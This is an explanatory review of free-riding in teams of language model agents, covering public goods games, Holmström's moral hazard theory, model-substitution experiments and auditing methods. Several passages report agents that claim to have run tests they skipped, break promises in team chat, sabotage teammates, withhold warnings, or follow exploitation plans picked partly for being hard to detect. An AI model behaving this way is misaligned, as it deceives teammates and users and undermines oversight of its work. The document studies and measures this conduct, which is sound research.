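# Free-riding by self-interested agents in cooperative teams of language models

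## What free-riding is in a team of language model agents

Free-riding means taking a share of a group's benefit while contributing less than one could, to save one's own resources or gain a private advantage. Economists and psychologists have long studied it in people, from tax evasion to group projects where some students sign work that others wrote. It can also occur in the teams of language models that developers now build. An agent here is a language model that acts in steps, exchanging messages or using tools, to carry out part of a task. A team is several agents working on one task whose result benefits all of them or their common user.

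Many teams put one agent in charge. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a search tool in which a lead agent reads the user's question, draws up a plan and starts several subagents, each with its own objective. The subagents search in parallel and send back condensed findings, which the lead agent uses to write a single answer. This uses about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill a model's work) as an ordinary chat. Other teams let the members pick their own work. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on coding jobs of twenty subtasks. They assigned the subtasks in advance in one experiment and let up to five agents claim them in the other. Some teams divide the work by role, with a planner, a programmer and a reviewer. In debating teams, every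 agent answers the same question, reads the others' answers and revises its own before a vote.

In all of these, the user mostly sees the finished product. A lead agent that receives a tidy summary does not see how many pages the subagent opened before writing it. Each contribution has a private cost, meaning the tokens, time, money or reward that the contributing agent gives up, while the benefit goes to everybody.

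### A game with four agents

The standard model of this temptation is the public goods game, in which the players' contributions are multiplied and split equally. Take four agents with 10 units each and let the multiplier be two. Each agent decides how much to put into a common pool, the pool doubles, and every agent receives a quarter of it whatever it gave. An agent's payoff is then

(10 − own contribution) + 2 × (total contributions) ÷ 4.

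If all four give everything, the pool of 40 grows to 80 and each agent ends with 20. If one agent keeps its 10 units and the other three give theirs, the pool of 30 grows to 60 and everyone receives 15, so the three givers end with 15 and the keeper with 25. Compared with full giving, the keeper gains 5, each teammate loses 5, and the team loses 10 in total. If all four keep their units, each ends with the 10 it started with.

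| Teammates who give their 10 units | Payoff from giving | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 |

A best response is the choice that earns a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here keeping earns 5 more than giving in every row, so it is the best response to anything the teammates might do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is for all four players to keep their units, which leaves them with half of what they could have had.

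The reason is the reward share, the fraction of the team's reward that goes to one agent. Each unit an agent puts in the pool creates two units for the team, but the agent's quarter share returns only half a unit to it. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) state in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that the dilemma exists when the multiplier (two in this example) is greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players. With four agents and a multiplier of five, each unit would return 1.25 to its giver, so agents would contribute out of self-interest alone. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to office work. A member of a six-person team who spends five extra hours on documentation gives up all five hours but gets only a sixth of the benefit.

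In real work, contributions seldom simply add together. A program with three sound modules and one broken one may be worth nothing, so a single shirker can lose the team far more than its own quarter. The game also assumes that agents value the units they keep, which needs explaining when the agents are language models.

### Where an agent's self-interest comes from

A self-interested agent acts on its own payoff, or its operator's, where this differs from the team's. Something has to make the payoffs differ. A language model does not pay for the chips it runs on, and in a system like Anthropic's, one company runs all the agents and one user receives the answer, so it is not obvious who would profit from a subagent that does less than its share.

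A developer can make agents self-interested by assigning each one a reward. In *Everyone Contributes!* (2025), each agent's reward formula combines a deduction for its own effort, a return from the team's success, a bonus tied to the contributions so far, and a penalty for everyone if the task fails. Prompts and reward-based training then push the agents to act on the formula. It is meant to make contributing worthwhile, but any formula that deducts for an agent's own effort also gives the agent an incentive to do less.

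A model may not pursue the payoff it is assigned. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave models explicit payoffs, checked whether they could tell which action paid them more, and then recorded what they did. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the payoffs correctly every time. Yet when helping a teammate lowered the agent's own payoff, Fable 5 still helped in 97.9% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. Malenfant concludes that understanding a payoff, following it and being willing to cooperate are separate properties, so an auditor cannot infer free-riding from the reward formula alone.

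The self-interest can also belong to the company that runs an agent, and the model may not be pursuing any payoff. *Achilles Heel of Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers teams whose members run on outside providers' servers, with a central system calling each one over the internet. The provider collects a fee and pays for the computing, so it keeps whatever it saves on the agent's work as profit.

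Training can leave models with habits that amount to self-interest even when nobody assigned a payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven agents play a fifteen-round public goods game in which they could join a group whose members could reward and punish each other. The prompts explained the rules and the history but deliberately left out any goal. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B gave an average of 18.7 out of 20 units per round, while agents running on o1-mini gave 5.4. The instructions were the same for both, so the gap has to come from the models. Both models date from 2024, and the figures are no guide to current ones.

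### Four forms of free-riding

Withheld effort is work, checking or information that an agent could supply but does not. In the simplest case, the agent does less work than it could. For example, in a coding team whose members choose their own subtasks, an agent could take the two shortest, leave the long ones to its teammates, and still share the credit when the program passes its tests.

An agent can do all of its own work well and still free-ride by withholding information that a teammate needs. In Malenfant's experiment, each agent must choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only a teammate can find out which. To do so, the teammate pays a basic price of 0.10 for the query and gives up a local reward worth 0.35. It can then post a warning on a shared board. If it answers its own question instead, it keeps the local reward, and the other agent has to choose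 without knowing which option is unsafe. The design follows the economist Bengt Holmström's account of why team members put in too little effort when they share the team's output.

In low-quality work, the agent delivers something worse than it could have delivered or than its operator promised. The clearest commercial example is model substitution, which means running an agent on a cheaper, weaker model than the one promised. Zhang and colleagues call this a "free ride" and simulate it by building teams on GPT-4o, then switching one role at a time to a Llama model, down to the small Llama-2-7B. The free-rider here is the provider, since the weak model may be doing everything it can.

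The remaining form is misleading output that passes for work, such as a claim to have run a test, a citation to a page the agent never opened, or a promise in the team chat that it doesn't keep. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, built an agent of this type for a four-player cooking game. Their "Reneger" announces that it will handle the pot and then does something else that the rules allow. It shows how the behaviour looks to an observer, but it is an imperfect example of free-riding because the experimenters produced it with a hidden prompt and the agent gains nothing by breaking its word. Misleading output often accompanies the other forms, because an agent that has skipped its work still has to submit something.

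### Loafing, inability, conformity and sabotage

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from experiments on people. In the 1880s Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how hard workers could pull or push a load, alone and together. According to figures cited in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979), one man pulled 63 kg, three pulled 160 kg and eight pulled 248 kg, about half of what eight men would have managed separately. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) went back to the original article and found that Ringelmann attributed the loss mainly to poor coordination. To find out how much of such a loss is reduced effort, Latané and colleagues had students in blindfolds and headphones shout as loudly as they could. Sometimes the students believed others were shouting with them when they were in fact alone. Those who thought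 five others had joined in shouted at 74% of their solo intensity, a drop that poor coordination couldn't explain. In real groups of six the figure was 36%, and the researchers attributed about half of the loss to coordination and half to reduced effort, which they named social loafing. A 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies by Steven Karau and Kipling Williams found the effect across many tasks and populations. The size of the effect depended heavily on how far others could evaluate a person's individual work and how much the task meant to that person.

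Not all of this applies to language models. Heo and colleagues code conversations with methods from research on human teams, but they don't use its categories of bad teammate, which they argue depend on social and mental mechanisms that language models do not share. Other writers use terms from human research more loosely. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses "cognitive loafing" for a model that gives up its own reasoning and goes along with a simulated majority. This behavior is conformity, which means adopting teammates' answers in place of one's own, whether or not this saves effort.

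The difference is easiest to see in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). Bertalanič and Fortuna ran debating teams of up to thirty agents and estimated how many independent agents each team was worth. On a set of 724 hard multiple-choice questions, thirty debaters produced no more variety of answers than a single agent. On harder arithmetic problems with free-form answers, thirty debaters were worth about 1.8 independent agents, compared with roughly 6 when each agent only reconsidered its own answer. These losses have the shape of Ringelmann's curve, but they arose because the agents agreed too much. No agent saved tokens, since all thirty wrote out an answer in every round. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) studies the same weakness in individual agents by surrounding one agent with peers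 who are wrong.

In principle, an agent that lacks the skill, tool or file it needs is not free-riding, because it is not contributing less than it could. Model substitution is harder to classify because the operator chose to use a less capable model. It is sensible to judge whichever party made that choice and kept the saving.

A saboteur, unlike a free-rider, benefits when the team fails. The free-rider wants the team to succeed, because its own share of the reward depends on that, but would rather someone else did the work. A saboteur may work hard, as another agent in Heo and colleagues' kitchen does when it carries half-finished ingredients to out-of-the-way tables. Zhang and colleagues also separate the two, classifying injected errors, leaked files and deliberate crashes as malicious attacks rather than free-riding.

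These distinctions depend on what an agent could have done and what it stood to gain, which logs don't record. A missing safety check looks the same whether the agent thought it took too much effort, did not know how to run it, or trusted a teammate who said all was well. As the price of queries rose in Malenfant's game, the model Muse Spark 1.1 made fewer of them, but it also produced fewer valid commands of any kind, so the drop in queries may not have been thrift. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is also generated text and may be wrong. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues avoid the question by counting any player that gives a quarter of its units or less as a free-rider. That works in a laboratory, where the rules fix how much each player has available. In a working team nobody knows how much each agent could give, and better evidence comes from experiments that vary what an agent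 gives up by contributing, or its ability to contribute, and check whether its behaviour changes.

### An agent whose role is redundant

Idleness is a poor sign of free-riding, because an idle agent may have had nothing to contribute. Anthropic reports that early versions of its research system started fifty subagents for simple queries. Suppose two of them could have answered the question and the other forty-eight did nothing. The forty-eight were not free-riding, even though they saved tokens and in a sense shared in the success. An agent's contribution is the difference its work makes to the team's result, and theirs would have been zero however hard they searched. The fault lies with whatever started too many subagents. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* defines free-riding as effort below the socially optimal level, which leads to the same conclusion because the optimal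 effort for a superfluous agent is zero.

Agents also idle because of the order in which work must be done. In the most sequential of Mieczkowski and colleagues' coding jobs, sixteen of the twenty subtasks depended on one another, and an agent often could not start until a teammate had finished. When the agents had to divide the work among themselves, they had more rounds in which they used tokens to exchange messages but completed nothing. A monitor that counted finished subtasks would flag these agents. One that counted tokens would pass them, and it would also pass all thirty debaters who agreed with each other.

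Backup roles are harder to judge, because whether they are redundant depends on what the teammates do. Suppose two agents review the same code and each independently catches a given bug 80% of the time. Adding the second reviewer cuts the share of such bugs that get through from 20% to 4%. In 84 runs out of 100 the second reading changes nothing, and someone who looked at one of those runs would call the role redundant. But over many runs the second reviewer catches four fifths of the bugs the first one misses, so if it skips its reading to save tokens, it is free-riding even in the runs where nothing goes wrong. If both reviewers run on the same model and miss the same bugs, the second reading adds almost nothing, and skipping it does the team almost no harm. The agent, or the company that operates it, could still be at fault if it knows the role is useless and withholds that information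 to keep collecting its share of the reward.

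## Measuring what a free-rider costs the team

How much a free-rider lowers a team's quality depends on how the team combines its members' work. In this example, four agents each have a quality between 0 and 1, which can stand for the chance that the agent does its part correctly. All four start at 0.9, then one saves effort and drops to 0.3. The table shows the team's quality under three simple rules for combining their work, and its last column shows the result when a second agent also drops to 0.3.

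| Rule | All four at 0.9 | One drops to 0.3 | Two drop to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

### Average, product and minimum

The average suits tasks whose parts add up, such as pooling several estimates of a number or writing separate entries for a catalogue. In these tasks, the three honest agents dilute the loss. Discussion can also push a team of language models towards an average. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's, and did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member even when the agents knew who the expert was. Compromising also gave them some protection against a member that gave bad answers.

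Multiplying the members' contributions suits a task whose steps must all succeed, such as finding a bug, writing the fix and installing it. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), which relates play in economic games to teams' scientific work, includes such a game, called O-Ring after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each of five workers pays for some amount of effort, and the game multiplies the quality of their contributions to get the team's output, so one worker who gives nothing reduces it to zero.

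The minimum applies when the worst part limits the whole. A program with four entry points is about as secure as the weakest of them, and a team that must wait for everyone finishes when its slowest member does. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar limit in pairs of agents. A pair with one strong and one weak model was on average about as accurate as a pair of weak models, apparently because the weak model could not follow the strong one's long reasoning.

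Under both the product and the minimum, one free-rider reduces the team's quality to a third of its former level. A second free-rider reduces it by the same proportion again under the product, but doesn't reduce it any further under the minimum.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, compared these ideas in a team of five agents that programmed the game Snake. The team had a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester, and its score was the share of six required functions that worked. All five agents initially ran on the model Qwen Plus, and the researchers switched one after another to the weaker Qwen1.5-32B. Teams with several weak members mostly did worse than the worst single swap would predict, and multiplying the losses from the separate swaps came close to the observed result. This is limited evidence for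 the product rule, because each version of the team had only about ten runs, and a weak engineer alone brought the completion rate to zero, which makes any product that includes the engineer's swap zero too.

The engineer's result also shows that the four-agent example is too simple in treating all members alike. In most working teams, some roles matter far more than others.

### Replacing one role with a weaker model

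Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, a model substitution experiment on seven frameworks, which are software packages that fix a team's roles and the order in which its members act. The frameworks were AutoGen, Camel, AgentVerse, Multi-Agent Debate, Reflexion, ChatDev and CrewAI. The teams worked on up to four tasks each: short programming problems, 196 mathematics problems, 175 multiple-choice general knowledge questions, and stories that had to include the answers to trivia questions. The researchers ran each swap of a single role from GPT-4o to a Llama model three times.

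Working alone on the programming problems, GPT-4o solved 88.4%, while the three substitutes solved 79.3% (Llama-3.1-70B), 56.7% (Llama-3-8B) and 12.8% (Llama-2-7B). In the more fragile frameworks, swapping in Llama-3.1-70B generally reduced performance by less than 10%, but swapping in Llama-2-7B could reduce it by more than 60%. AgentVerse and CrewAI were the most robust, losing at most 40% and 34%, both in mathematics. Camel failed to complete some tasks. Weak models can cause such failures because they often return text in a format that the next step of the program cannot read.

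The effect of a free-rider also depends on the software around the agents. One exception was CrewAI, which kept working on the programming problems even with Llama-2-7B in the team. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the framework discarded the weak model's replies because they were so badly formatted, and that another agent supplied the answer. A slightly better free-rider might have done more harm, because the framework could have read its replies.

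The role mattered as much as the model. When the researchers replaced the role that produces the code, AgentVerse lost 20%, Reflexion 78% and Multi-Agent Debate 79%. Replacing any other single role in these frameworks caused no such loss. The two large losses are about the size of the gap between GPT-4o and Llama-2-7B working alone, so the strong teammates seem to have made up very little of the difference. In Multi-Agent Debate, the decisive role is the moderator, which reads the two debaters' arguments and submits the final program. Earlier work found hierarchical teams more robust, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it corrupted only the debaters. Such teams are still vulnerable to a free-rider at the top.

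In the debate team, adding more free-riders did little further damage once the moderator, the decisive role, was weak. A weak moderator alone lowered performance by about 80%, and weakening the other roles as well lowered it by another 8%. In AgentVerse, the damage depended on which other role was weak along with the solver. The solver writes the code and the critic comments on it. Weakening both was far worse than weakening the solver together with the agent that recruits the team or the one that judges the result, with a gap of 50%. A strong critic could probably repair much of a weak solver's work. A test that changed one role at a time would make the critic look unimportant.

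Surprisingly, the debate team did better when its debaters were weaker. Zhang and colleagues suggest that free-riding does less harm in a competitive team than in a cooperative one. A simpler explanation is also possible. The debate starts from a solution that GPT-4o has already written, and weak debaters may have given the moderator fewer persuasive reasons to abandon it when it was correct. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and under either one it would be rash to conclude that debaters can slack off without harming the team's results.

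In a further experiment on the programming problems, one agent submitted answers that looked plausible but were subtly wrong. The share of solved problems fell by 90.5% in AgentVerse, by 79.4% in Multi-Agent Debate, where the faulty agent was the moderator, and by 30% to 45% in the other frameworks. AgentVerse had held up best of the three when its solver was only weak. A weak model's mistakes are often easy to see, since the code crashes or the format is wrong, and a critic can send the work back. Errors that look like competent work are harder for the critic to spot. An agent that only wants to save tokens has no reason to make its errors subtle, so these losses are best read as a bad-case estimate of the harm from misleading output.

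### Tests with 2026 models

Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of the losses they measured are out of date. Newer experiments confirm that the role matters, but their results are less consistent.

In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested two-agent teams in which a planner writes a short plan and an executor carries it out with tools. The table gives success rates from three of their five benchmarks. For the software repairs, the strong model is GPT-5.4 and the weak one is any of four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For the other two tasks, the strong model is the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and the weak one is the 4-billion-parameter version.

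| Task | Both strong | Weak planner | Weak executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | 68.2% | 28.1–64.2% | 11.8–39.8% |
| Queries to medical records | 92.0% | 62.0% | 88.0% |
| Questions on financial documents | 57.3% | 60.0% | 20.0% |

Each figure is uncertain by roughly two or three points either way, so most of these gaps are real. A weak executor greatly lowers scores on the financial questions but barely affects those on the medical records, where the main difficulty is choosing the right query. A model's size is also a poor guide to how well the team will do. When Qwen3.5 planned software repairs for GPT-5.4, the team scored 28.1% with the 27-billion-parameter version and 47.9% with the 4-billion-parameter version.

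Free-riding sometimes does not reduce the team's accuracy. On competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 in both roles solved 80.2% of the problems at $1.283 each. With the larger Qwen3.5 as executor, the team solved 80.6% at $0.108 each, about a twelfth of the price. A provider who promised Claude as executor but secretly supplied Qwen could have kept nearly all of the difference, and a customer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed. The executor is also the more tempting model to replace, since across all the tasks it typically cost about six times as much to run as the planner.

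In larger teams, changing one agent's model usually has little effect on success. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, built teams of four to six GPT-5.4 agents for four kinds of work and replaced the model behind some agents with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Averaged over the possible combinations of swapped and unswapped teammates, the typical swap changed the team's success rate by 1.2 percentage points, and 46% of swaps improved it. The main exception was the coder, whose replacement lowered success under every communication structure the researchers tried. Replacing the orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work and assembles the answer, changed success by between −4 and +3 points. This seems to conflict with the 80% loss from a weak moderator, but GPT-OSS-120B is a far better model than Llama-2-7B.

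The same substitute cut success from 68.2% to 20.4% when it served as Jiang and colleagues' software executor. It probably did more harm there because the executor did all the editing and testing alone, whereas several members of Lu and colleagues' teams had overlapping skills.

A team's loss also depends on how well the honest members cope. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ran each task with the model alone, in a team where nothing went wrong, and in a team where a teammate caused a problem. On tasks they could solve alone, frontier models lost 3.2 points in the team where nothing went wrong and 25 points to the problem a teammate caused. Open-weight models lost 17 and 42 points, respectively. The study included several kinds of problems, so the 25-point loss doesn't measure the effect of free-riding in particular, but it suggests that bad teammates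 still harm better models' performance.

Heo and colleagues measured a smaller loss from a member that breaks its word in their cooking experiment. With GPT-5.4 mini in all four places, an honest team served 7.4 soups on average, while a team containing the Reneger, which misbehaved about 30% of the time, served 6.0. The agent that left ingredients in awkward places did the most damage of the three types of bad teammate, cutting the average to 4.7, and it was also the most damaging in teams running on Gemini and Qwen models.

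Guarding against bad teammates reduced the output of a team that had none. When Heo and colleagues told the agents to work out who was causing each delay and confront that player, the team with the worst teammate improved from 2.7 soups to 4.8. But a team with no bad member fell from 8.0 to 5.0, because the agents kept interrupting one another over ordinary delays. That 37.5% loss is larger than the loss caused by the Reneger. Where free-riders are rare, a team could easily lose more output by guarding against them than it would lose to free-riding.

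### Taking too much from a shared pool

An agent can also free-ride by overusing a resource the team shares, such as a token budget or a limited number of calls to an outside service. The damage then spreads over time, which is usually not true of the damage from withheld effort.

Suppose a pool holds 100 units, and whatever the agents leave in it doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of 100. If four agents take 12 units each, they leave 52 and the pool refills, so they can continue indefinitely. If one of them takes 25 instead, the first round leaves 39 units, which grow to 78, and the second leaves 17, which grow to 34. In the third round the agents try to take 61 units, which empties the pool. In the public goods game described earlier, the team lost 10 units when an agent kept 10, but here one agent taking an extra 13 units a round ends everyone's income within three rounds.

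The greedy agent also ends up with less, because even if it gets all of the last 34 units its total is 84, whereas taking 12 units a round for twelve rounds would have given it 144. Unlike keeping one's units in the public goods game, draining a pool benefits an agent mainly when it will leave soon or expects others to drain the pool first.

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, ran experiments of this kind with groups of four agents that shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution for up to twelve rounds. One agent in each group was uncooperative in one of six ways:

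- greedy exploitation, or taking more than a fair share
- strategic deception, with promises that it did not mean to keep
- threats to drain the resource if the others objected
- punishment of agents that broke the rules, even at its own expense
- first-mover advantage, or grabbing so much early on that the others had to accept less
- panic buying, for fear that the others would take everything first

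The next table averages over these behaviours. Overuse is the share of withdrawals that exceeded what the resource could sustain.

| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Overuse, all cooperative | Overuse, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8.3% | 62.9% |
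| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34.0% | 76.7% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24.4% | 31.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43.0% | 80.0% |

The greedy and first-mover agents destroyed the resource fastest. Deceptive agents took longer, and the punishing agent did the least harm because it acted only after someone else had broken the rules. With GPT-5-mini, the average agent's total catch fell from 120 units to 55.

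Only the two GPT models kept the resource intact when everybody cooperated. The Mistral-7B groups collapsed after one round with or without the uncooperative agent, so it made no difference to their survival. The uncooperative agent was also unusually well equipped. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote five plans for it, picked the best one partly for how hard it would be to detect, and revised it after every round. When the researchers supplied a plan without this selection and revision, the agent did much less damage. The figures therefore measure what a determined exploiter can do and are weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would try.

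When a team must reach a threshold, one member giving too little can make the whole team fail. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), groups had to fill a common pool to a target, and Qwen3-235B often gave nothing in the last round. Of the 323 failed mixed groups that included it, 92% would have reached the target if it had given 2 units whenever it gave nothing. This figure is calculated from the recorded games and assumes that the other agents would not have reacted to the change. Groups with more generous members, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20, reached the target even with Qwen3-235B on the team. Their teammates covered the shortfall, so the group's result alone would not have revealed the free-riding.

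Inaction may be a more common problem with a shared budget than overuse. In *Worse Together* (2026), agents working for different users shared a budget too small for all their jobs. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once, compared with only 10% and 25% in teams of sixteen. This pattern is consistent with no agent taking responsibility for deciding whose job comes first.

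### Measuring the loss in a working team

These results vary too much to predict how much a free-rider would harm a particular team. It is better to measure the harm directly by weakening one role at a time and keeping everything else the same.

The replacement should match the suspected behaviour. To measure the effect of model substitution, an auditor can use the cheaper model that a provider would plausibly substitute, with the same instructions and tools. For withheld effort, a closer match is the same model with a smaller token allowance or fewer searches. Removing the agent altogether measures the effect of its absence, which can be much larger. When Lu and colleagues removed the orchestrator, success fell by 16 to 34 points, although giving its job to a cheaper model had made little difference.

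The comparison also has to be repeated over many tasks, because the same team gets different results from one run to the next. Suppose a team solves 70% of its tasks. If two identical teams each attempt 100 tasks, chance alone will produce a gap of up to about 13 points in 95% of comparisons. With 1,000 tasks each, that margin shrinks to about 4 points. Detecting a 1.2-point effect, which is typical of Lu and colleagues' teams, would take more than 11,000 tasks per team. Giving both versions the same tasks and comparing them task by task narrows the margin. Running the same few tasks many times helps less, since it reveals little about how the team would do on others. If an auditor tests five roles at the usual 5% threshold, there is up to a 23% chance that at least one harmless swap will appear to matter.

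Success has to be measured by the quality of the finished work. In the Snake experiment by Xu and colleagues, a weak tester made the game worse but made the team look more efficient, with more lines of code per token and lower costs, because it found fewer faults for the engineer to fix.

If swapping in a cheaper model saves $1 per task and lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points, the swap is a net loss whenever a success is worth more than $20. A team that chooses the cheaper model itself can spend the savings on more attempts. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), teams with a total budget of $100 scored higher with GPT-5.4 mini workers than with GPT-5.5 workers on one long programming job (20.88 against 19.68), but lower on another. When a provider makes the swap in secret, the customer pays full price and gets no extra attempts.

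Testing one role at a time doesn't show how much roles matter when they can make up for each other, like AgentVerse's solver and critic, so such pairs need a test in which both are weak. The expense is manageable for small jobs. In Lu and colleagues' teams, testing every role once, including the runs of the unchanged team, cost about $12 for office tasks, $119 for programming problems and $510 for long research questions.

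## Checking whether the team's rewards favour holding back

An auditor can often work out from the rewards alone, before any agent has run, whether an agent would gain by holding back. The calculation comes from economics, where *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) analysed groups whose members share what they produce while nobody can see how hard each of them works. Moral hazard is the temptation that arises when an action burdens one party and is hidden from the others.

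### Holmström's model

Each agent in the model chooses how much effort to make, and the others cannot see its choice. Their efforts produce a joint output, which everyone can see. Each agent alone bears the burden of its effort and receives a share of the output.

More effort benefits the team when it adds more to the output than it costs. It benefits the agent only when the agent's share of the addition is larger than the cost. The rewards therefore favour free-riding whenever

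reward share × added output < private cost < added output.

The public goods game described earlier meets this condition because each unit costs the agent 1 and adds 2 to the output, but returns only 0.50 to the agent.

A larger share would solve the problem for one agent, but the extra would come out of its teammates' shares and weaken their incentives. Holmström's best-known result is that, in general, no split that pays out exactly the team's output makes efficient effort a Nash equilibrium. Efficient effort levels are those that maximise output minus everyone's costs of effort.

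Suppose the output of four agents is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of *e* costs its agent *e*²/2, so each further bit of effort costs more than the last. The efficient effort is 1 each, because beyond that point more effort costs more than it produces. The team then produces 4 at a total cost of 2, which leaves 2. If each agent receives a quarter of the output, it stops at an effort of 0.25, and the team produces 1 at a total cost of 0.125, which leaves 0.875. If the output is split 70/10/10/10, the favoured agent raises its effort to 0.7, the others drop to 0.1, and slightly less is left, 0.74.

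A cleverer payment rule, with bonuses and fines that depend on the total, doesn't help either. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes that fills gaps in Holmström's proof, explains why. In the four-agent example the argument runs as follows:

1. All four agents start at the efficient effort, and one of them cuts back until the output has fallen by 0.01.
2. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs about as much as it produces, so this agent saves about 0.01.
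3. To deter the agent, the rule must cut its pay by at least that much.
4. Any of the four could have caused the same drop, and only the total is visible. The rule therefore has to cut everyone's pay by about 0.01, or 0.04 altogether.
5. The payouts always add up to the output, which has fallen by only 0.01. At least one agent's pay must therefore fall by less than it would save, and that agent gains by cutting back.

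The argument fails if the team may pay out less than it produces. In Border's example, each agent gets a fixed payment if the output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. Suppose each of the four agents gets 0.9 when the output is at least 4. Full effort costs an agent 0.5, while even the smallest shortfall would lose it the whole 0.9. The payments total 3.6, so somebody outside the team has to keep the remaining 0.4, and the entire output whenever the team misses the target. Holmström assigns this role to the principal, the party the team works for. The rule also has a second equilibrium in which no agent makes any effort, because none could profitably reach 4 alone.

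### Where teams of language models differ

When one company runs all the agents, their rewards may just be numbers in a prompt or a training program, which don't have to add up to a fixed total. The developer can credit each of four agents with the whole team score, giving every agent a share of 1 and removing the conflict from the formula at no expense. Companies that divide a customer's fee can't each receive the whole fee, so Holmström's result is a bigger problem for teams with several operators.

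Effort is also less hidden than in the model, since most operators log tokens and tool calls. Even rough evidence of effort can change the result. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that a split that pays out all the output can secure efficient effort if the team can rank its members by effort, even with errors. Logs are an imperfect basis for this ranking, though, because ranking by tokens would reward needlessly long answers. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed in the Coming Labor Markets* that billing by the token already does so.

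A lead agent usually sees less than the logs contain. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) give three reasons in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. First, the text a subagent has read stays in its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Second, it is hard to tell from a model's weights why it acted as it did. Third, the reasoning behind an answer usually stays hidden, so the lead agent gets an explanation written afterwards.

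Holmström's proof also requires output to fall gradually as effort falls, but much of what language models produce either works or doesn't. If one bad module breaks a program, any agent's low effort can make the whole program fail, so even an equal split of the reward can make full effort an equilibrium.

Some of the model's other assumptions matter less often:

- The agents meet only once. Partners who expect to work together again can punish a shirker later. An agent with no memory of earlier runs cannot, although its operator can.
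- The agents do not mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that paying out less than the output does not generally secure efficient effort from agents that dislike risk. With such agents, a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone but one member when output is low, can sometimes secure it while still paying everything out. A company that runs thousands of small jobs has little reason to worry about the risk in any one of them.
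- Only effort is hidden. In *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017), the example is a cycling team, in which each rider also has private knowledge of how well he is likely to perform that day. An agent may likewise be the only one to know that a tool has failed.

The assumption most in doubt is that agents pursue their payoffs at all.

### A game with a hidden danger

Malenfant's experiment with secretly unsafe options, the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, tests this. In its basic form, two agents each own a case, a list of four options with visible values. One option in each case is unsafe. In Malenfant's worked example, the first agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the second's are worth 11, 10, 7 and 5. The most valuable option in each case is the unsafe one, so the right choices are the options worth 8 and 10. In the standard version of the game, the most valuable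 option is always unsafe, but the agents aren't told this.

An episode has four stages:

1. In the observation stage, each agent reads its own case.
2. In the work stage, each agent either answers an easy question about its own case, such as which option has the lowest value, or pays a query cost to learn which option is unsafe in its teammate's case. A correct answer to the easy question earns a local reward of 0.35. An agent can't do both.
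3. In the note stage, an agent that paid can post an unsigned warning on a board that both can read.
4. In the final stage, each agent chooses an option from its own case. It earns 0.15 if it picks the most valuable safe one. If both agents do so, the team earns another 1.00, or 0.50 each under an equal split.

What an agent learns by paying is useless for its own choice. Its only return is its share of the team's 1.00.

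To find the boundary, assume that the teammate is certain to pay and post a correct warning, and that both agents act correctly on any warning they get. The agent's own 0.15 is then safe whatever it does in the work stage, because it depends on the teammate's warning. By paying, the agent gives up the query cost and the local reward of 0.35, and it gains its share of 1.00. Paying is worthwhile when

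reward share > 0.35 + query cost.

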